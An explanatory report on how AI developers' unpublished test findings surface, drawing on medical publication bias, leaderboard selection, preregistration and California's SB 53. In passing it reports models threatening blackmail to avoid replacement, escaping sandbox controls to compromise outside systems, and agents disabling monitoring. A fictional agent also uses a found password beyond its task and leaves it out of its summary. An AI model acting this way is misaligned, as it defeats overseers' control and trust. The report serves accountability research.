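# How undisclosed risk findings from internal AI testing come to light

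## What is an undisclosed risk finding?

An undisclosed risk finding is a test result or observed event that bears on an AI model's risk and that the model's developer has not published. Companies that build large AI models test them before and after release to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it misleads users or acts against its instructions. They publish some of what they learn and keep the rest internal. The published findings usually appear in a system card, which some developers call a model card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

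This report counts a finding as undisclosed if it has not been published, even if the company has sent it to a regulator in confidence. The definition applies regardless of intent, so it covers both a result that an engineer overlooked and one that an executive ordered staff to keep quiet, though most people would judge the engineer and the executive very differently.

A team led from Cambridge examined 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and found that 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no data from outside testing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The largest developers promise to disclose more, but their commitments vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are their published rules on which risks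 they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Grades for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, scored highest. The grades measure commitments, and a company may publish more or less than it committed to.

### What testing leaves behind

An internal evaluation is a test of a model run by or for its developer, who controls the results. In the simplest kind, staff give the model a fixed set of tasks many times and a program scores the answers. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company also monitors models during training and use, and conducts adversarial audits. Adversarial auditing is a form of red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* defines misalignment, the opposite of alignment,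 as behaviour that diverges from what a system's developers or users intended.

A fixed test gives a failure rate, while monitoring gives alerts from real work, where nobody set the number of trials in advance. Red teaming tends to give a worked example of a weakness. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe how a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The evaluation record consists of all the logs, transcripts, scores and reports these methods produce, along with the messages staff write about them.

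A rate measures how often a model does something under set conditions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage in test scenarios at roughly twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 worked inside a fictional company. Emails there showed that a newer system would soon replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the fictional engineer, and no real person was harmed.

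A misalignment incident is an event in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Such an incident can happen during a test. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has published a technical account of the incident. Incidents can also lead to new tests. After one internal model misbehaved in use, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the failures it had observed.

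The distinction matters for disclosure because a rate and an incident report cannot replace each other. Readers need the number of runs and the conditions to interpret a rate, while an incident report should give the sequence of events, the cause and the names, or at least the number, of those affected. When OpenAI published six incident reports in September 2026, it warned that they did not show how often misalignment occurs. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI also called them an initial set, not a comprehensive account of the cases it knew of, so it may have known of others that it did not publish.

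A finding also doesn't have to concern a product that anyone can buy. All six of those reports dealt with unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Developers use such models for their own research, code and safety tests, often with access to systems that no customer touches. System cards cover this work badly because a card normally appears when a model goes on sale, so a model that never goes on sale may never get one. Charnock and colleagues add that internal work with no link to a particular release can go unreported even when the cards are thorough.

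### One result on its way to the public

The following example shows how a finding gets lost. The company, model and numbers are invented.

A developer is preparing a coding agent for release. Staff run it on 400 programming tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. In 12 runs, the model comes across an administrator's password, uses it to enter a machine outside the task, and finishes the job from there. In 3 of those 12, its summary for the user does not mention the password.

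The raw log has 400 transcripts, each thousands of lines long. The scoring program checks whether the finished code works, and it does in all 12 runs, so they count as passes. That result will stand unless someone reads the transcripts with another question in mind.

Suppose an engineer does notice. Her internal report gives a figure of 12 in 400, or 3%, and describes the three incomplete summaries. The report is already missing information. She searched only for uses of that one password, so her count misses any other way out of the sandbox, and a colleague had deleted the crashed runs before she began.

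The developer retrains the model and repeats the test. This time the model uses the password in 2 runs of 400, or 0.5%. The managers who decide on the release receive a two-page memo with the new figure and the phrase "low residual risk". The memo doesn't mention the incomplete summaries, because nobody checked for them in the second round. The managers approve the release.

Finally, the system card combines the test with several others in which nothing similar happened, for a total of 2,000 runs, and reports that the model exceeded its permissions in 0.1% of safety tests. Every figure along the way is correct, but the rate fell thirtyfold between the engineer's report and the card. Retraining reduced it by a factor of six, and the larger denominator by another factor of five. The card also omits the incomplete summaries, which were arguably the most worrying part.

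Real documents show the same kinds of loss. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 gave only results obtained after the company had added safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how developers compress internal evidence into scorecards, threshold statements and short summaries. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for fuller reporting, would have testers state whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and which audiences received the results and when.

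The amount of detail a reader would need to recover a finding depends on the step at which information was lost. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what a company can share about its internal tests into levels. The lowest is bare assertions, a middle level adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the highest adds full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. With sample sizes for each test, a reader of the invented card could work back from 0.1% to 2 runs in 400. The reader would need the engineer's report to learn of the original 12 or the three summaries.

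### Five explanations for a missing result

A missing test result doesn't prove that a company is hiding one, because the company may never have run the test. In that case there is no finding for a leak or lawsuit to reveal, and the fair complaint is that the company didn't run the test. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened from the company's silence alone. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a "frontier" model, but the missing card doesn't show whether tests were never run or were run and not published. The Cambridge count of 25 agents without published results is ambiguous in the same way.

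A company may also run a test and report nothing, as Google did for a time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had undergone internal testing before its release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the model card. It did so weeks after the model's release, and one governance expert called the card "meager". A developer can therefore report on its testing when it chooses, without any outside discovery.

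Softening and aggregation are harder to catch because the developer can point to a published sentence, as with the invented 0.1%. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely has enough detail to show "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". The temptation remains when outsiders are brought in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on assessors who work inside a developer, gives the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness. There may be pressure to leave it out of a summary because it did no damage.

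Other findings are known to an authority but not to the public. In September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that it held a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German wiki, but it would not say when the report had arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission knew before the press did.

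Finally, a result may sit in the logs without anyone recognising its importance, as with the 12 runs that the scoring program passed. The company can then deny in good faith that it knows of any problem. OpenAI attributed its incidents partly to insufficient controls to catch them, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company's admission that an internal model showed unwanted behaviour which its existing deployment tests "had not captured". Staff noticed that behaviour because they were watching. When nobody is watching, the finding can come to light only if the company has kept the logs and someone re-examines them with a better question.

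Unless nobody ran the test, there is a finding to uncover, but the right remedy depends on why it went undisclosed. An order to hand over reports will bring out a result that managers suppressed, but it will do little to bring out one that appears in a transcript and was never included in a report.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers have reasons for withholding results, and some of them are good. Each reason needs to be checked for whether it justifies withholding only the details of a finding or also the fact that the finding exists.

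The most obvious reason to withhold a finding is that publishing it could be dangerous. If red teamers get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, the transcript should stay private. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* accepts that transcripts can reveal hazardous information, and proposes that companies redact them or restrict who may read the riskiest reports. The developer can still publish the fact that the model gave such help, how often it did so, and what has changed since. But news that a method for defeating a safeguard works may prompt others to look for it, which supports delaying disclosure until the safeguard is fixed.

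Security works similarly. A description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and if the flaw is in another company's software, that company should hear of it first. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete and withhold the details because of security and legal obligations, as Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

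Protecting trade secrets justifies less withholding. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that figures on computing power, or information about how an internal model relates to those on sale, could reveal a company's strategy to competitors. They propose publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to auditors and regulators. The problem is harder when the model itself is secret, because any report on it reveals that it exists. In its September reports, OpenAI described such a model only as "an unreleased Astra-family model".

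Privacy concerns apply mainly to transcripts and to data that a model accessed without permission. A developer can remove names and messages and still report the event. The people whose data was involved arguably have the strongest claim to know about it.

Legal exposure and embarrassment are different because the mere existence of a finding can harm the company. Plaintiffs and regulators may use a published admission, and publication may also draw public criticism. Anthropic met a backlash on social media after it published the Claude Opus 4 results, and Goldman thought that other companies might be less forthcoming as a result. There is also a serious argument beyond self-interest, which Charnock and colleagues raise themselves, that developers have a motive not to look too hard if every bad result must go public. They suggest confidential review by third parties as one way out. The worry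 seems a reasonable argument for telling an auditor or an authority before the public, but a poor one for telling nobody, since no outsider could then check whether the company fixed the fault.

Release schedules explain much of the ordinary delay in disclosure. OpenAI conceded, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that it had often waited to collect several cases in one report or had added them to the system cards of new models. It did this for convenience, and its new targets of six business days for cases ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation suggest that it can report without waiting. Complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

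A model can do harm even if a company never offers it to outsiders, as Brundage and colleagues point out. For example, a model for internal use only was the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in. The claim that an unreleased product needs no report is therefore the weakest reason for not disclosing a finding.

The company that holds a finding usually also judges whether a reason for withholding it applies. None of the 12 safety frameworks graded in 2025 contained a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Some later contracts address this problem. In November 2026, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind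 Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect what they can conclude.

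## How do missing test records differ from missing publications?

An assessor inside a company can see what a published report leaves out, but everyone else has to infer it. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. They call it publication bias, the distortion that arises when a study's results affect whether it gets published. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called it the file drawer problem. In his worst case, journals print the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, and the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of documented cases, found examples involving about 50 treatments.

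Reviewers can often detect an unpublished clinical trial because it left a trace outside the control of the people withholding it, such as an entry in a public registry or a file at a drug regulator. An undisclosed AI test usually leaves traces only inside the company that ran it.

### How medicine finds missing trials

The simplest way to detect unpublished studies uses only the published ones. A reviewer plots each study's effect size against its precision on a funnel plot. Small studies are less precise, so their results scatter more widely around the true value than those of large studies, and the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers did not publish small studies with disappointing results, one corner of the funnel will be empty.

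An empty corner in a funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias, and *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns against equating asymmetry with that bias. For example, *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* points out that small trials may use a more intensive treatment and so have larger effects. Reviewers also need enough studies to tell a real gap from chance. The usual rule is more than ten, according to *The safety profile of mesenchymal stem cell therapy administered through intrathecal injections*, although that review tested for asymmetry and included only nine trials.

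Trial registries give firmer evidence. Researchers register a trial's design and the main outcome they plan to measure before they have results. A reviewer can later look for the matching article. If there isn't one, the result may be missing, and if the article emphasises a different outcome, it departs from the registered plan.

Regulators' files are an even better source. A company seeking US approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the failures. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the literature for matching articles.

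The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that the team thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 appeared without conveying one. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The drugs' overall effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and for individual drugs the gap ranged from 11% to 69%. The team could not tell whether researchers and sponsors had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them.

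The FDA files also show how a published trial can mislead. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 trials, including these 74, and found ten negative trials that were reported as positive. The articles had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Nobody could have established this without the FDA's reviews. Combining trials has a similar effect. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of the 74 trials appeared only in publications that merged several trials. Readers could find the individual result on the original question, whether the drug worked better than a placebo, for just 22% of the trials published this way.

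Researchers can use the FDA files to check the weaker methods, because the files show which trials are missing. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012) drew funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs and saw no sign of asymmetry, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. They also tried two statistical corrections. One cut the estimated effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) by 99%, even though every fluoxetine trial had been published and the FDA data gave nearly the same effect as the journals. The other came close to the FDA's figures for only some drugs.

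Registries also have gaps. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Six of the trials had no matching article. All six were negative, and the team lists no registry number for any of them, so a reviewer who compared only the registry with the journals would have missed them all. Still, journals reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, up from 11% for the older drugs. The United States had meanwhile introduced rules on registering trials and reporting their results, but with only 15 negative trials it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from these rules.

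Even an honest journal article is only a summary. When Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined the influenza drug Tamiflu, its reviewers turned from journal articles to clinical study reports, which manufacturers write for regulators. These reports describe a trial's plan, methods and results at a length no journal would print. The nearest equivalent in AI is an engineer's internal report, together with the transcripts it is based on.

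### The same methods on AI tests

A funnel plot needs many studies of one question, which are rare in AI. *Evaluation Cards* brings together about 102,000 public results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, which is too few for a funnel plot. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. These differences could reflect selective reporting or different ways of running the test, and it is hard to tell which because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. A collection of public results also omits any red teaming that a company hasn't published.

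Comparing a registry with published reports usually isn't possible because there is no registry. The *Evaluation Cards* database has a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan filed before the test, and the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some testers do preregister, even though the database doesn't show it. UK AISI, for example, has said that it does, according to *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026).

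Developers' safety frameworks are a poor substitute for a registry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the 12 companies a median overall score of 18% and found their commitments, which commonly used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. A reader can tell if a company promised a test of cyberattack skills and published nothing on the subject, but not if it ran five such tests and published only two.

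An outsider can also build a crude register of tests from a company's earlier reports. If the system card for one model includes a test and the card for its successor doesn't, the outsider can ask about that specific result. The company may have a good reason for the omission, such as every recent model getting a perfect score. This method cannot find a test that the company has never published.

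Researchers could use the FDA's files to find unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA received the results of both failed and successful trials before it approved a drug. In the United States and the European Union, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without that kind of approval. An authority may hold some of the developer's reports, but it has no complete set of test results to compare with the published ones.

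Unlike a drug, which is the same molecule from one trial to the next, a model can also change several times in a month under the same product name, as the company alters its training, standing instructions and safety filters. Two contradictory failure rates for the same product may therefore both be correct. A reviewer would need to know exactly which version each tester used before treating the rates as repeated measurements of one thing.

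The largest difference is how many people know a test took place. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, but a developer can test a model in an afternoon on its own computers, with no outsider involved, and delete the results the same day. Statistical methods for detecting missing results don't help much when one party owns all the data and has published a single number.

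### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In one AI case, unpublished test results left traces outside the developers because another organization ran the tests. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let a small group of companies test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

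The team collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025, recording which models took part and how they answered questions about their identity. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that process images had another 16 from Meta. The team found no private variants from academic laboratories.

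To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two copies of the same model without telling the organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was consistent with chance. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance every time. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model that had both looked good in internal tests scored 1059 and 1097.

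This second gain is partly legitimate. If one variant is better and the company releases it, its higher score describes the product. The ranking is misleading to the extent that the gain came from luck or the public gets a different version from the one visitors rated. According to Singh and colleagues, the Arena didn't guarantee that the two versions were the same. They also simulated how the advantage grows with the number of variants, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

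Several of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why the site seemed to show their model less often than others. The Arena published a policy the following month that promised consistent treatment, but the authors say the disparities continued. They recommend that the Arena ban the withdrawal of scores and limit each company to a fixed number of variants, perhaps three at a time. They also accept that there are valid reasons for private testing and suggest the problems may have grown out of a series of small concessions. The organisers rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any provider was welcome to submit more models.

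The researchers could count the missing results for Meta's private variants because members of the public had unknowingly taken part in the tests, but only the Arena and Meta had the scores. The researchers could not have counted missing results from a red-teaming exercise on a company's own servers.

### Eight runs and one published rate

The same kind of selection can make a safety test look better than it should. Suppose a developer tests eight configurations of a model, each on a separate set of 50 dangerous prompts. The configurations have different standing instructions and filters, but all give harmful answers at the same underlying rate of 10%, so the average run will have 5 harmful answers.

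For any one configuration, the chance of 2 failures or fewer is the sum of the chances of none, one and two:

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.005 + 0.029 + 0.078 = 0.112

A single run has 2 or fewer failures about 11% of the time. The chance that all eight runs have 3 or more is (1 − 0.112)⁸, or about 39%, so there is a 61% chance that at least one has 2 or fewer. In that case, the developer can pick that configuration and report a failure rate of 4% or less without falsifying anything, and the staff may sincerely believe that they have found the best filter.

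Stating the sample size would help a little, because the standard 95% confidence interval for 2 failures out of 50 is about 0.5% to 14%, which includes the true rate of 10%. But the calculation assumes that the developer ran the test only once and would have reported any result. A reader who doesn't know about the other seven runs will take 4% as the best estimate, which is less than half the true rate.

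Suppose the eight runs had 7, 4, 5, 2, 6, 8, 3 and 5 failures. Pooled, they give 40 failures in 400 prompts, or 10%. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a pooled rate of 4% or lower is less than one in ten thousand. Registration would also expose the selection. If the developer had publicly listed all eight runs in advance and then published one, readers would know that seven results were missing and could ask for them.

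The 61% depends on the runs being independent. If the developer had used the same 50 prompts each time, and the configurations tended to fail on the same ones, the results would vary less by chance from run to run, leaving less variation to exploit. Pooling suits this case because the configurations are equally good and every run measured the same thing. In the previous section's invented example, the system card pooled different tests, which made the failures harder to see.

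If one configuration is safer than the rest, the pooled rate will understate its safety. The developer should test the chosen configuration again on new prompts and report that result. A configuration that won by luck will probably fall back towards 10%, while a better one will stay ahead. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest deciding at the start which tests will guide development and which will assess the finished model.

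### How to read a record without a methods section

A journal article explains its methods for readers who weren't involved in the study. Staff write internal test reports for colleagues who already know how the test worked, so a leaked or court-released record may give a failure rate and little else. Readers should try to find out how the test was run before relying on the record.

An original file with its creation dates and run numbers is better evidence that a record is authentic than a screenshot, which is easy to alter. The company's response can also help, since a spokesperson who says that a document lacks context has not denied that it is real. Gaps in the run numbers, or a table with fewer rows than the stated total, suggest that the record is incomplete. There may be an innocent reason, as in the invented example, where a colleague deleted crashed runs.

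A test result is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model the staff tested and which safeguards were on. Developers test models throughout training, often with the filters switched off to see what the model can do without them. A high failure rate from such a test shows how much depends on the filters, but it doesn't show that customers faced the same risk. Settings also matter, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *Evaluation Cards* compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had filled in 17%. The settings may therefore be recorded only in the developer's internal records.

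What a failure rate shows depends on how the testers chose the prompts. Red teamers look for prompts that defeat a model and keep the ones they find. If a team collects 50 prompts that defeated last month's model and 30 of them defeat this month's, the 60% failure rate shows that the repair was incomplete, but it is almost no evidence of how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. Interpreting the failure rates from Meta's internal tests, which became public through a lawsuit, also requires knowing how the prompts were chosen.

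A failure rate depends on whether the tester counts prompts, attempts or whole conversations. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 10% of attempts, and the tester tries each prompt five times and counts it as a failure if any attempt gets a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, 41% of the prompts will count as failures. If a memo gives only the percentage, a reader can't tell which rate it is. The rate can also depend on who decided what counted as a failure, because human reviewers and automated graders can disagree.

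An excerpt can mislead whether the company, a whistleblower or a plaintiff selected it, though readers tend to suspect the company's selection and trust the others. With the same eight configurations, there is about a 65% chance that at least one run has 8 or more failures. A critic who obtained all eight reports could then quote the worst and truthfully state a failure rate of 16%, while the company quotes 4%. The remedy is to ask for the other seven reports, which an auditor with access to the logs may be able to get but a newspaper reader usually can't.

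### Registration, commitments and reporting fields

Several proposals would give AI tests the external record they now lack. *PREP-Eval* is the most detailed plan for registering tests. Before collecting any data, evaluators would file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a repository that records the date. Afterward, they would file a report alongside the plan and explain any changes. Carro and colleagues argue that this is necessary because recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information on whether the company ran benchmarks it didn't report.

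A developer could defeat the scheme by running the test first and registering it afterwards. This is a greater danger in AI than in medicine, because a model test can take hours, while a drug trial takes months. To counter it, the proposal has reviewers comment on the plan and ask for changes, which is awkward for a developer who already has the results. The proposal also allows the plan to stay private. A private plan may still hold the staff to what they planned, but it won't reveal a missing result unless an outsider knows the plan exists.

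The authors concede that their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work or evaluations on very short timelines, and that it may not fit everything a large laboratory does. Those exceptions cover many of the relevant risk findings, because red teamers often discover a weakness by following up an odd result, and nobody can register an incident before it happens. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* adds that a registered plan doesn't guarantee that the test measures what it claims to. Registration would work best for fixed tests before a release, where a company might otherwise run eight tests and report one.

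A cryptographic commitment lets a developer show that a file has not changed since a given date. The developer publishes a hash of the file, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from it, and keeps the file itself secret. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. Once the developer releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

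*PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* (2026), a funding appeal for software from the Estonian company Falsify, applies this to pass marks. Before a test, the developer records the threshold, the measure, the dataset and other details in a file, and an independent service timestamps the file's hash. Falsify claims that this proves the pass mark was set before the test, but not that the result is right. It also acknowledges that the software has no standard way yet to tie the file to evidence from the run, and that adoption is close to zero. To show the need for its product, Falsify read 29 case studies from a Singaporean testing programme and reports that a reader could work out the rule for passing in only 3, though it has a commercial interest in a low count. It also reports a good objection from an assurance firm, that the firm's own assessment plans already fix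 the criteria before testing.

A developer could commit to results in the same way by publishing a hash of each log as soon as a test ends. If a court or regulator later obtained the log, an expert could check that nobody had edited it since. But nobody could learn the log's contents from the hash, and the developer could choose not to publish one for an embarrassing run. It could also commit to eight different pass marks and later reveal only the one that the model met. To prevent such omissions, the developer would have to number its commitments in a public register, and someone would have to check the register against the company's computing records.

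Reporting fields are the easiest remedy to adopt, since they need no new technology or advance planning. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts, asks developers to explain what their tests of chemical and biological risks measure, how they ran them and how the results affected decisions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, asks evaluators more generally to provide enough information for others to understand and trust a result. *Evaluation Cards* addresses missing records more directly, with a proposed question about earlier, unreported runs. However, its platform displays omissions without grading or penalising them, and the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation filled in, so a voluntary field will probably stay empty where it is most needed.

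Solving the eight-configuration problem would require only two fields, one for how many configurations the developer tested and one for how it chose the published result. A developer could lie in both, but if it reports testing one configuration and an employee or investigator finds the other seven, they have proof of a false statement. Without those fields, the developer could say it had merely left the other tests out.

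## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

For years, AI developers disclosed test results mainly because they had promised to. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models and their safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Neither promise carried a penalty for lateness, and Google, which made both, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before publishing its model card.

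Legislators have since made some of these promises legally binding. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026. Both require developers to disclose more to government than to the public, and their definitions exclude many findings a reader might expect the rules to cover.

### What California requires developers to publish

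The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

Nearly everything in the act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack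 or a serious crime such as murder or theft. A chatbot that encouraged suicidal users one at a time could contribute to more than 50 deaths without meeting this definition, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The act lets the company decide what those approaches are, so a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to commission any. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

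Making a company's own promises enforceable gives it a reason to promise less. The 12 frameworks graded in 2025 already relied on phrases such as "may consider", and a lawyer is unlikely to advise replacing them with firm commitments that the company could be fined for breaking. The 30-day rule offers some protection, since a company that weakened an existing promise would have to justify the change publicly, but it doesn't address promises that were vague from the start.

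Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Google would now break the law if it repeated its Gemini 2.5 Pro reporting delay with a model above the computing threshold.

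However, the act requires only a summary, and only of assessments the company carried out under its own framework. A company could comply with a short statement that a model stayed below a threshold, without disclosing the number of runs or what happened in earlier versions. The eight-configuration problem from the previous section would remain.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, which excludes giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the company's own researchers use therefore needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. This leaves a gap, because a company that made no assessment in a given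 quarter has nothing to summarise, though its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

### Which incidents must developers report to California?

SB 53 also requires frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
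- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so it is the most likely to cover a finding from internal testing. It excludes deception that occurs within an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, a developer would have to report deception that its own tests elicited, and might run fewer of those tests.

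A recent case shows that applying this category takes a lot of judgement. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such agents would be acting outside an evaluation, and disabling a monitor subverts it. But careful people could still disagree about whether the agents used deception or merely changed a setting they had permission to change, and about whether the episode demonstrated a material increase in the risk of a disaster.

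The category for harm from a catastrophic risk is also unclear. A narrow reading covers only disasters that have caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A wider reading covers any event of the listed kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack, that causes some harm, even if the harm is far below those figures. The narrow reading would exclude nearly every incident that developers have disclosed so far.

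The developer first decides whether it must report an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's process for doing so. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Staff follow an internal response plan to decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then investigate it and analyse whether any law requires a report. If they decide that none does, the state receives no automatic notice under the act that the question arose.

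A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, even though outsiders have often noticed problems first.

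If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to notify that organisation. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require it.

### False statements, penalties and confidential filings

Frontier developers may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

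This ban may cover more than the duty to publish does. A company can sometimes mislead readers with a true statement by omitting facts that would change its meaning. A prosecutor could argue that a published 4% failure rate is misleading if the company withheld seven worse results. The company would reply that it had reported its chosen configuration accurately and in good faith. Its internal records would be the best evidence for either side, so resolving the dispute would again depend on access to them.

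The act allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later demand that version. The act has no similar rule for raw logs and transcripts, so a developer may delete these sooner.

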